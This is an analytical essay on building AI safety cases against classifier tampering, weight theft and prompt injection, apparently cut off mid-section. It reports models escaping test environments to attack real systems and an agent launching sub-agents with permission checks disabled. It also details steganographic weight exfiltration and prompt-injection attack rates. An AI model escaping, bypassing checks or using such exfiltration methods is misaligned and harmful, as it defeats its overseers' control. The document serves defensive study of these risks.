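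A developer can record a residual risk when it has no practical way to stop an attack. For example, a well-resourced state might be able to steal the weights despite the best defenses the developer can afford. Barrett and colleagues, following an existing assurance method, want someone to assess the severity and likelihood of any remaining doubt and explicitly accept it. The safety case should name that person and give the reasons. If the risk is too large to accept, the developer has to delay the release or change the model.

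CASCADE also allows a developer to transfer a risk to someone else. A contract could make exempt customers responsible for protecting their logins, which might encourage them to be careful. But if someone used a stolen login to make a weapon, the public would suffer the harm, so the contract only weakly supports the top claim.

Standards offer little help in choosing between these responses when safety and security conflict. The Safety Critical Systems Club's working group on the subject was still drafting guidance on evaluating and trading off the two kinds of risk after it released its 2025 framework (*Security Informed Safety Working Group*).

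### Step 5: Look for one compromise that defeats several claims

Assessing the claims one at a time can make a safety case look stronger than it is. In Clymer and colleagues' design, the classifiers block harmful material and log each incident. The developer uses those incidents to decide which accounts to ban, and uses the jailbreaks that the output classifier detects to train better defences. A single act of tampering with the output classifier could therefore let harmful answers through, reduce bans and slow improvements to the defences.

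NPSA suggests asking whether the parts of a system share vulnerabilities, whether an attack would invalidate the assumption that its barriers fail independently, and whether the same attack could disable the means of recovery. In the filter example, the most damaging target is probably the tool that installs software on the servers. An attacker who controlled it might be able to replace the filter, route answers around it, create exempt accounts and silence the alarms, which would defeat all four claims.

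The developer can separate the protections, for instance by running the alarms on a system with different administrators and a different installation tool. This costs money and slows down urgent fixes. Or it can leave them connected and count them as one, which is cheaper but weakens the case. The case should not present connected protections as independent, because a reviewer who multiplies their failure probabilities would greatly underestimate the chance that they fail together.

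### Step 6: Name what would reopen the case

A developer can review its safety case on fixed dates, after particular events, or both. Regular reviews catch gradual changes, such as attackers getting better, while reviews triggered by events catch sudden ones, such as NPSA's example of the release of a tool that lets less capable attackers do what previously took more skill. Using both is better, provided that somebody is watching for each event and has a deadline for acting on it.

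After all six steps, the filter case might look like this:

- Top claim: from the end of training until the developer withdraws the model, attackers up to the level of organised criminal groups cannot use it, or enable others to use it, to give novices significant help with biological weapons.
  - Claim 1: the filter blocks nearly all harmful answers.
    - Evidence: skilled testers needed weeks to get past it.
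    - New claim 1.1: the filter on the servers is the one they tested.
      - Evidence: signature checks, two-person approval and regular test requests.
  - Claim 2: every answer passes through the filter, except answers to exempt customers.
    - Evidence: the design of the service, which returns an error if the filter fails.
    - New claim 2.1: criminal groups and individual insiders cannot copy the weights.
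      - Evidence: a separate, confidential security case.
  - Claim 3: exempt customers are legitimate researchers.
    - Evidence: vetting records.
    - New claim 3.1: nobody else can use their accounts.
      - Evidence: physical login keys, and alerts for unusual use.
  - Claim 4: the developer closes any new way around the filter within a month.
    - Evidence: a response plan and the results of drills.
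    - New claim 4.1: no single account or tool can disable both the filter and the alarms.
      - Evidence: an outside team's attempt to do so.
- Residual risk: a state steals the weights and a copy reaches novices. The chief executive has accepted this risk in writing, with reasons.
- Reopen the case if: there is credible evidence of a stolen copy, an exempt account is hijacked, a test request gets through, or the developer adds a new way to use the model.

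The new top claim is longer and covers fewer attackers. The old one appeared to cover every attacker, but there was no evidence about thieves, hijackers or insiders to support it. A decision-maker can now see that releasing the model means accepting some risk that a state will steal it, and can refuse to accept that risk.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 report

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a real example of much of this procedure, although it does not use a tree of claims. Published in May 2025, it argues that the company's safeguards met its standard at the time, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic read the standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the likeliest routes to harm, rather than protection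 against every route. It considered seven:

| Route to weapons help | Anthropic's main reason for thinking the risk is low |
|---|---|
| 1. A publicly known jailbreak that works on most questions | Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and Anthropic can fix them quickly |
| 2. A jailbreak the attacker finds alone | Others would probably find and report it first |
| 3. A jailbreak bought on the black market | The seller would have to keep it from everyone who might report it |
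| 4. Abuse of a trusted user's exemption | Anthropic vets these users, monitors their use and looks for leaked keys |
| 5. Theft of the weights for private use | Theft would be very hard for "the vast majority of attackers" |
| 6. Theft followed by wide release of an unguarded copy | The thief would also have to avoid Anthropic noticing and shutting the copy down |
| 7. Harmless-looking questions that add up to weapons help | The classifiers are designed to block these too |

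Anthropic listed theft and exemptions alongside jailbreaks, treating security breaches as ways its safety argument could fail. Route 6 also distinguishes the thief from the person who builds the weapon.

The evidence is much stronger for jailbreaks than for the other routes. In a public challenge using an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight, spending an estimated 50 hours each on average. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and might be less robust, but still expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

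The discussion of theft is two short paragraphs long and includes no test results. It refers to a separate security standard, which is a reasonable way to link two cases, but it doesn't identify the minority of attackers who might succeed. The reasoning about wide release is also weak. Anthropic might be able to get a website taken down, but it couldn't recover the weights if thousands of people had already downloaded them.

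None of the seven routes involves someone deliberately altering the classifiers. The closest case is in a footnote, where Anthropic writes that if the output classifiers went down and the model kept answering, this would be somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected such failures to be rare. That may be reasonable for accidents, but an attacker could cause a failure on purpose and try to hide it. The public report is redacted, so the internal version may include more on this.

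Anthropic also committed to reassessing its argument at least once a year, and before releasing a significantly different model or offering a new form of access such as fine-tuning (further training by customers). It said it would monitor for changes such as public jailbreaks, leaked credentials and differences between products, and take corrective action within 30 days of learning of one that could materially weaken the argument. The list does not mention suspected theft of the model weights, though theft would invalidate more of the argument than most of the listed changes.

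### The objection from safety engineers

A safety engineer might say that all of this starts too late. Feakins and colleagues argue that developers who drop the established methods can't justify their safety cases by citing the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. They want developers to identify hazards systematically, try to eliminate each one before trying to reduce it, and keep a hazard log, a running list of hazards and the actions taken on them. A named risk owner should decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

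Trying elimination first is especially useful against theft, because a thief gets a less dangerous model if the developer has kept dangerous biology out of the training data. Feakins and colleagues doubt that developers can remove all such material, because the datasets are so large. Their worked example therefore relies on two kinds of safety training, one based on human feedback and one that teaches the model to reason about safety rules. In the example, they don't mention that a thief might be able to undo both with further training.

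Developers have a partial reply, and the paper concedes much of it. Unlike cars, AI has no industry standard that sets safety requirements, and many quantitative methods from other engineering fields will probably work poorly on systems this unpredictable. The system cards and test results that developers publish already serve some of the purposes of a hazard log. Developers could add that their safety cases continue after release, since Anthropic and Clymer et al. both plan for continued testing.

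This is a good answer to demands for failure rates or a particular diagram. It does not excuse the lack of a hazard log or a risk owner, because a developer can have both without an industry standard or a reliable probability. With a log, the engineers who designed the output filter could have recorded "someone alters the filter" on the first day, and the risk owner would have had to deal with it before release.

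## Arguing that the model's weights will not be stolen

Claim 2.1 of the revised filter case is that criminal groups and individual insiders cannot copy the weights. The only support for this claim is a separate, confidential security case. Most of the safety argument depends on that security case, so its writers and reviewers need to know what it must prove, about which attackers, and from what date.

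### What a thief gets

The standard work on protecting model weights is a report by RAND (2024). It notes that someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use the model "without restrictions or monitoring", and that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND estimated at the time that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, the 200 answers in the earlier example of a novice's weapons project would cost about a dollar if each ran to a thousand tokens, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

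A stolen copy comes without the developer's filters and account monitoring, which can matter a great deal. In 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but limited Mythos 5 to invited users because of its skill at hacking. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of that report, the two models have identical weights, and Fable 5 runs behind broader classifiers. Anyone who stole the public model's weights would therefore also have the restricted model.

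A thief can train away the model's refusals, or look for an internal version that has fewer of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) separately assesses one such version, Claude Opus 4.6 "with reduced refusals".

Because the developer can't recall a stolen copy, theft affects claims about the model's abilities as well as claims about its safeguards. Suppose the developer argues that the model can't quite guide a novice through the hardest step of making a weapon. If the model is only hosted, that has to remain true until the developer withdraws the model, but if a copy is stolen, it has to remain true for as long as anyone keeps the file, even as people find better ways to prompt the model, train it further and connect it to tools.

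### Why the argument starts before release

Developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training so that they don't lose weeks of work if hardware fails. Someone could steal any of these copies, so the safety case has to cover theft before release.

The period before release can be long, because developers use new models themselves before selling them. Anthropic's February report says that Opus 4.6, like the company's other frontier models, "was deployed first within Anthropic, then released externally." Anthropic used it for research, model training and security, sometimes with no human operator involved.

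Some models are never released. Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company had no plans to release (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). The report describes it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). If Anthropic wrote safety cases only for releases, its most capable model wouldn't have one. Its Risk Reports avoid this problem by covering internal models too.

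Axios also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because the company couldn't rule out that it had critical cyber capabilities. The delay keeps the model away from customers who might misuse it but doesn't prevent theft. A model that its developer considers too dangerous to sell is also an especially attractive target for thieves.

Release changes the risk. Before release there may be only a few copies of the weights, but many researchers want direct access to them. Afterwards the developer puts copies on many servers, often in data centres owned by other companies. Rud.is reports that Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity. A security case should probably treat the two periods separately, and it should apply until the developer has deleted every copy, including those of retired models.

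### RAND's attackers and security levels

"The weights are secure" is too vague a claim to test. RAND made it more precise by sorting attacks into five operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5) and defining a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) for each.

| Class | Who it describes | Rough resources for one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
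| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

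For each level, RAND lists measures that it thinks should probably stop attackers of the matching class. For SL5, RAND says only that a claim that its measures would stop such attackers would be plausible.

The levels summarise expert opinion. RAND asked 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies which attackers could carry out which attacks. The published scores are rough averages, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. Interviewing experts is a reasonable way to study something that has rarely happened. But because the levels rest on opinion, a developer with every SL3 measure in place has followed good advice and still has to argue that the measures would stop an OC3 attacker in its own buildings.

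A safety case uses the scale to make a claim of the form "the weights are protected against attackers up to X". The writer should choose X based on the harm the case is about. If the top claim concerns novices making weapons, X has to include anyone who might steal the model and then publish or sell it. If the writer started from the developer's current defences instead, X would always match what the developer had already achieved.

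For Claim 2.1, with X set at OC3, the security case might look like this:

- Claim 2.1: from the first dangerous checkpoint until the developer deletes the last copy, attackers up to OC3 cannot copy the weights.
  - Claim A: the developer knows where every usable copy is.
    - Evidence: an inventory that includes backups, test versions and partners' data centres, and a search for copies missing from it.
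  - Claim B: no single person or account can read the full weights.
    - Evidence: access rules, and an attempt by trusted staff to break them.
  - Claim C: an intruder who reaches a server holding the weights cannot send them out before the developer notices.
    - Evidence: upload limits, and drills that measure how long detection takes.
  - Claim D: the defences work together as well as separately.
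    - Evidence: an outside team with OC3 resources tried to steal a decoy file and failed.

A developer can run the test under Claim D. It would take ten professionals several months and cost up to $1 million, far less than the developer spends on training. At OC4 the test is less convincing, because a contractor can't legally tap a telephone network or plant an agent in a supplier, although an intelligence service could do both. At OC5 no realistic test exists, so the developer has to rely on design and expert judgement.

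Even a well-supported claim about one attacker is not enough to estimate the combined risk from many. If the defences have a 95% chance of stopping any one criminal group, and 20 groups each make a separate attempt, the chance that all 20 attempts fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In practice the attempts wouldn't be fully independent, since the developer would learn from the early ones and several groups might use the same flaw. Even so, the developer should state in the safety case how many serious attempts it expects over the life of the model.

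### What developers protect against now

Anthropic's August 2026 report gives the fullest recent public account. According to rud.is's summary, the company's protections cover cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of "zero-day" flaws (those the software's maker doesn't yet know about). Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

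A claim that excludes sophisticated insiders corresponds only roughly to SL3. RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates, so the claim falls short of SL3 in one important respect. The safety case also needs to define who counts as an insider. A technician at a cloud company, for example, may have physical access to the machines but no permission to read the weights, and a reviewer should ask whether that person is an insider, an outsider or neither.

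Anthropic lists ten controls. The table groups them by the step in a theft that each one obstructs.

| What the thief has to do | Controls |
|---|---|
| Pass as a trusted employee | Hardware security keys; approved devices only; hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts; rejection of privileged commands from unapproved network locations |
| Run hostile software | Only approved programs can run |
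| Get from the first compromised machine to the weights | Division of the network into separate segments |
| Open the weights | Approval by two people |
| Get the copy out | Upload limits; restrictions on where cloud storage can be |
| Avoid notice | Central monitoring that looks for unusual activity |

The list covers every stage of an ordinary theft, and several of the controls would hinder a careless or dishonest employee as well as an outsider. But the public version redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which. An outside reader can't tell, for example, whether the upload limit applies to every server that holds the weights or only to most of them. Someone who can see the full text has to check the caveats before relying on the list.

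The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a set of security practices for models with "High" capability, including layered defences, restricted access and audits, but doesn't tie them to a class of attacker. For "Critical" capability, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* instead uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could significantly help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for one that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate it.

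Google DeepMind's format is the easiest for a case writer to use because each security level is already matched to a type of attacker. Its SL2 recommendation is a low bar, though, because SL2 isn't designed to stop OC3 attackers such as criminal syndicates, which might well sell a stolen model to someone who wanted a weapon. OpenAI's promise to halt is stronger than a promise to meet any particular level, but a reviewer has to work out which attackers its listed practices would stop. Since a framework records only what a company intends to do, the safety case also needs evidence that the company has done it.

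### Testing one control: the upload limit

An upload limit caps how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. Frontier models take up terabytes, so a low enough cap should make theft slow. It is a useful control to examine because anyone can check the arithmetic. For two terabytes and a limit of 10 megabits per second:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 18.5 days

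Uploading the uncompressed file would give a security team two and a half weeks to notice the theft. If the thief can first compress the file sixteenfold, the upload takes 1.16 days and can be finished within a weekend.

A limit this low is realistic for some services. Ten pages of text come to about 30 kilobytes, so a service that sends ten pages a day to each of a million users needs less than 3 megabits per second on average. Adding half an hour of audio per user per day, at 64 kilobits per second, raises this to about 1.3 gigabits per second. An intruder who could use all of that capacity could copy out the two terabytes in under three and a half hours.

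In practice an intruder couldn't use all of it, because the developer can inspect outgoing traffic and block anything that doesn't look like an answer to a customer. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider an attacker who has already broken into the server and gets around this inspection with steganography, which means hiding data inside ordinary-looking content. The attacker opens fake accounts, asks the model for text, images or speech, and receives a small piece of the weights in each answer. Their formula for the number of days this takes is:

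T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is its compressed size as a fraction of the original. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the developer has a fixed chance p of detecting the attack each day, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has 10,000 accounts that each receive half an hour of speech a day. The attacker can hide data in a tenth of that speech and faces a 2% daily chance of detection. Stealing the uncompressed weights would take 139 days and succeed about 6% of the time. Compressing them sixteenfold would cut the theft to less than nine days and raise the success rate to about 84%. If each account received only ten pages of text a day instead, stealing even the compressed weights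 would take more than eleven years.

The formula leaves out some things that would help the defender. Ten thousand accounts are more conspicuous than ten, but p stays the same however many the attacker uses. Compressing terabytes of weights also takes a lot of computation on a machine the developer monitors. Other omissions would help the attacker. Brown and colleagues exclude anyone who can plug in a drive and walk out with it, and an upload limit is useless against that person. A developer also has to move weights between its own data centres over fast links.

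Sixteenfold compression is well beyond the roughly fourfold that companies usually use. They compress models to run them cheaply, so the compressed version has to work immediately, whereas a thief can repair a damaged copy later with extra training. Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They grouped the parameters, replaced each group with the closest entry in a short codebook, and did the same to the remaining errors. They then retrained the result on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the data used to train the original. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the repaired model lost 1.6% on a standard test of general knowledge. The same retraining applied to random numbers produced a model that did no better than guessing, so the compressed weights had retained the original model's knowledge.

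Brown and colleagues call this sixteenfold compression. If the original used 16 bits per parameter, 1.15 bits is closer to fourteenfold, and the upload would take 1.3 days. That difference is small, but the original precision can matter a lot. If a developer already stores its model at 4 bits per parameter, compressing it to about one bit shrinks it only fourfold, and uploading a two-terabyte model would still take more than four and a half days. A safety case that relies on an upload limit should specify how many bits per parameter the stored model uses.

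The evidence for larger models is weaker. With a much smaller repair budget of 50 million tokens, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 scored 48.5 on the same test at 1.52 bits per parameter. That beat the best existing method, which scored 34.0, but was well below the score of about 70 that Alibaba, its developer, had reported for the original. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, Brown and colleagues suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible, which would cut the upload to less than three hours. They based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not show that a repaired model still worked. Only the leading companies can test the method on a frontier model, so a developer should test it on its own model before claiming that an upload limit would make theft take 18 days.

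Brown and colleagues also studied three defences:

- Making the weights harder to compress, so that the upload takes longer.
- Making the weights a moving target, for instance by altering them regularly so that pieces copied on different days do not fit together.
- Adding a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern that shows where a stolen copy came from.

They found the watermark the most promising because it is cheap and reasonably robust, but it works only after the theft. It might deter an employee who fears being identified, and it could help investigators, but it barely supports a claim that a foreign state can't steal the weights. The other two defences bear directly on Claim C.

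### The record of theft

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, found no confirmed case of weight theft by December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since.

However, RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and possibly two, in which a leading model's weights had leaked permanently. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and copies were soon circulating online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Mistral's chief executive said the copy was compressed and watermarked. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so these leaks are better evidence about the risk of sharing weights than about the risk of someone breaking into servers.

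The related breaches of 2026 involved a kind of attacker that RAND's classes don't describe. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the models had broken out of a testing environment.

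Two weeks later, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without cyber safeguards for a test, and reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Thezvi notes that the models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that Anthropic found out only when the events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. Separately, contractors obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview for about two weeks in April, but did not reach its weights.

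These incidents bear on whether a developer would notice a theft of weights, though none of them was one. The August report, which rud.is summarises, describes another incident, in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and monitoring covered neither the agent nor its sub-agents. People found out only because one sub-agent deleted a large number of other jobs. Copying a file would not have caused such disruption, though upload limits might still have stopped the copy from leaving. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass. Even so, a security case should treat the developer's own models as possible insider threats, since they may have more access than most employees. Anthropic's reports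 consider the possibility of a model copying itself out, but thezvi doubts that the company could reliably stop a future model from doing so.

The lack of confirmed thefts gives some support to a claim that the weights are safe from attackers up to OC3, but very little to a claim that also covers states. A criminal group would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, and the developer would hear about it, whereas an intelligence service would use the model without revealing the theft.

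The incentive to steal model weights is also growing. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that six Chinese firms extracted abilities from American models through distillation, which requires no access to the weights. Rud.is points out that as developers block distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

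### Whether to deploy while a state could steal the model

If no developer can keep out a determined state, a rule against deploying dangerous models until someone can would prevent every leading company from deploying them. RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from governments, so the rule could block deployment for years. People disagree about whether such a delay is a reason to reject the rule.

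Part of Anthropic's argument for continuing to develop and deploy its models is that doing so passes "a societal cost-benefit test". Its February report reached this conclusion because the work kept the company in a position to do useful things such as informing the public about AI. Anthropic estimates both the risk its own models add and the risk if every developer behaved as it does. A developer that stopped alone would remove only the risk from its own models, and a state could still steal a similar model from a competitor.

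A safety engineer would find this argument unsatisfying. It is about what one company can change, and it could justify almost any level of danger as long as competitors were equally exposed. British regulators would not accept it from the operator of a dangerous plant. Thezvi objects more specifically that there is no reason to presume the result "would not be quite bad" if Model 2 got out.

A state can steal a model that its developer never releases, though both sides tend to treat deployment as the decision that matters. Keeping a model internal helps mainly if the developer also isolates it. RAND notes that commercial models have to be available online at all times, which limits how far they can be cut off from the network. A model with 50 internal users could run on servers with no outside connection, but much of that advantage disappears if 2,000 employees and their agents use it all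 day for coding. The risk of theft depends most on the developer's earlier decisions about whether to train the model and where to keep it.

How much state theft matters also depends on the top claim. Leading states already employ weapons scientists, so a state that steals a model able to coach novices gains little biological knowledge. The danger is that the copy leaks further, and a named person can reasonably accept that residual risk if the reasons are written down. But if a model can automate AI research, a state would want it for that ability and could begin using it on the day of the theft. For such a model, "protected against attackers up to OC3" leaves out leading states, the attackers who matter most, and a developer that can't claim more has no good argument for keeping the weights on a networked server.

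## Arguing that prompt injection will not cause serious harm

A developer can't claim that planted instructions will never hijack its model, because testers regularly manage this with the best models available. It therefore has to argue that successful attacks won't cause serious harm, whereas for weight theft it can plausibly claim that most attackers will never copy the weights. Most successful prompt injections do little damage, but how much one can do depends on what the hijacked agent can read and change. The model's developer often doesn't know this, because other companies build agents on its models, so those companies need to supply part of the argument.

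### Why models follow planted instructions

A language model receives its input as one sequence of text. When an assistant summarises an inbox, that sequence contains the developer's rules, the user's request and the emails. Markers show where each part begins, but the model processes the markers and the emails in the same way. Developers train models to disregard instructions that appear in an email or a web page. Trained models have a strong tendency to do so, but they can still fail on wording that the training didn't cover.

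Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form, such as in the surname box. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the surname to the database separately, so the database never runs the surname as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent boundary between instructions and data, and that the flaw may never be fully removed. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025.

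Training a model to ignore every instruction in its data wouldn't work either. A user who asks an agent to "deal with the requests in this email" wants it to follow some of the email's instructions, and the agent has to judge which ones.

### Two claims and the evidence for each

A developer can argue that attacks rarely succeed, or that a successful attack can't do much. Suppose an agent at a chemical plant reads emails from suppliers and adjusts the equipment. A case that uses both arguments might look like this:

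- Top claim: instructions planted in an email will not lead the agent to cause a serious accident.
  - Claim 1: attacks rarely succeed.
    - Evidence: success rates for attackers who adapt to this agent and its safeguards.
  - Claim 2: a hijacked agent cannot cause a serious accident.
    - Claim 2.1: it can change only four settings, each within a safe range.
      - Evidence: the equipment's own controller rejected every other command that testers sent.
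    - Claim 2.2: an engineer approves every large change.
      - Evidence: the approval panel is out of the agent's reach, and engineers turned down dangerous requests in drills.
    - Claim 2.3: text in an email cannot add to the agent's list of actions.
      - Evidence: a review of the agent's design and code.

The evidence for Claim 1 comes from a sample of attacks, so it goes out of date when somebody invents a better one. Claim 2 is easier to test thoroughly. Testers can remove the model, send whatever commands they like through the agent's tools, and see how much harm they can do. The result doesn't depend on how an attacker words an email, and it usually still holds when the model changes. The case should therefore rest mainly on Claim 2 wherever a hijacked agent could do serious harm.

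Claim 1 is still useful because small harms add up. Suppose a retailer's agent can issue refunds of up to $50 and receives five emails a day that contain planted instructions. At a 1% success rate, attackers would get about 18 refunds a year, worth roughly $900. An attack that worked 90% of the time would raise the loss to about $82,000. Limiting the agent's total refunds to $100 a day would cap the loss at $36,500 a year whatever the success rate, although honest customers would sometimes have to wait.

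### How often attacks succeed

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that attacks written by professional testers had hijacked a browser agent running the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, in 31.5% of attempts. The test covered 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic had switched off safeguards that its product always runs, so no customer faced quite this risk. With the strongest set of safeguards, which Anthropic calls auto mode, the rate fell to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts.

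In auto mode, probes flag anything the agent reads that looks like a planted instruction, and a separate classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives rates for browser agents, which visit websites; computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through its screen; and coding agents, which write and run software. The table below combines figures from the two cards. "With safeguards" means auto mode for browser agents and probes alone for the others. Every figure is for a model that reasons before it answers.

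| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, July | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Browser, July | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Browser, September | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Computer use, September | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Computer use, September | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Coding, September | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Coding, September | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
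| Coding, September, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Coding, September, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The setting affects the rates at least as much as the model does. Probes cut the coding rates by about four-fifths or more but did not change the computer-use rates, which were already very low. A developer that quoted only its browser results would mislead readers about its coding agent.

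Rates from different tests are hard to compare. In an earlier post about its browser extension, Anthropic gave a rate of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 comes from a test with different attacks and scenarios, so the higher rate may be due more to the test than to the models getting worse.

The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, since no attack got through auto mode in any of the 129 scenarios. This is a very good result, but it doesn't establish that attacks never succeed. If attackers could break 2.3% of scenarios like these, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about one time in 20. In the September version of the test, the testers had also developed their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. The zero result for Fable 5.1 therefore doesn't show what would happen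 if skilled attackers targeted Fable 5.1 with auto mode on.

Both cards also compare Claude with models from OpenAI and Google, using a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. The September version replays 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attacks come from public competitions and were chosen because they worked on several models. The figures below are the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

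| Model | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |

Most of the other companies' models in the September test scored between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose to publish these comparisons. Gray Swan tested Claude without protections specific to prompt injection and tested the other models as the public gets them, possibly with such protections. If anything, this difference would understate Claude's lead. The Opus 5 figure more than doubled between July and September because Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks, so the two columns aren't comparable.

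### What fixed tests miss

Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". It cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr and colleagues tested published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Many defences that had stopped nearly every attack in their designers' own tests failed against these attackers. A fixed test measures only how well a defence handles known attacks, which its designers may have seen while building it.

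The coding figures in the table come from an adaptive tool called Shade, also made by Gray Swan. Shade tries an attack and revises it based on what the model does, using automated search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trains it against earlier Claude models on 40 scenarios, then runs it unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario.

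In September, Gray Swan introduced a version of the Shade attacker that had trained for longer on a wider range of attacks. Its success rate against Opus 5 without safeguards was 90.93%, compared with 2.68% for the older version on the same 40 scenarios. A safety case that relied on the lower figure would have needed rewriting.

Anthropic regards the new attacker as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do so well. Shade practised on the exact scenarios in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target agent works and risks detection with every attempt. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who plants text on a web page and hopes that some agent will read it, but weaker for one who can buy the same agent and practise on it privately. Shade also never trained against the newest models, and an attacker who did might do better. For an agent that could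 cause serious harm, the writer should plan for something close to the higher figure.

The September card also describes a safeguard against misuse passing most requests in one test to a model that attackers could hijack more easily. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like hacking, a classifier sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Planted instructions in coding tasks often look like hacking. In the test with the original Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and attackers hijacked it 9.77% of the time. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

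These results don't show that Fable 5.1 is nearly immune without this fallback, because the classifier didn't divide the requests at random. It may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8 and left Fable 5.1 with the weaker ones. Running the whole test with the fallback switched off would show how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks on its own.

On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, attacks succeeded on 0.06% of the requests that went to a fallback model and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 answered directly. A developer that had run only this benchmark would have wrongly concluded that the fallback was harmless.

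In July, Anthropic reported that Shade's attacks on Opus 5 in coding succeeded 0.56% of the time, and in September it reported 2.68%. The fallback probably explains most of the rise, because the September test included it and it sent 57% of Opus 5's requests to Opus 4.8. A safety case should therefore give the attack success rate for the whole system that customers use, including any other models that may answer.

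### Repeated attempts

As with theft, a low success rate offers limited comfort if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

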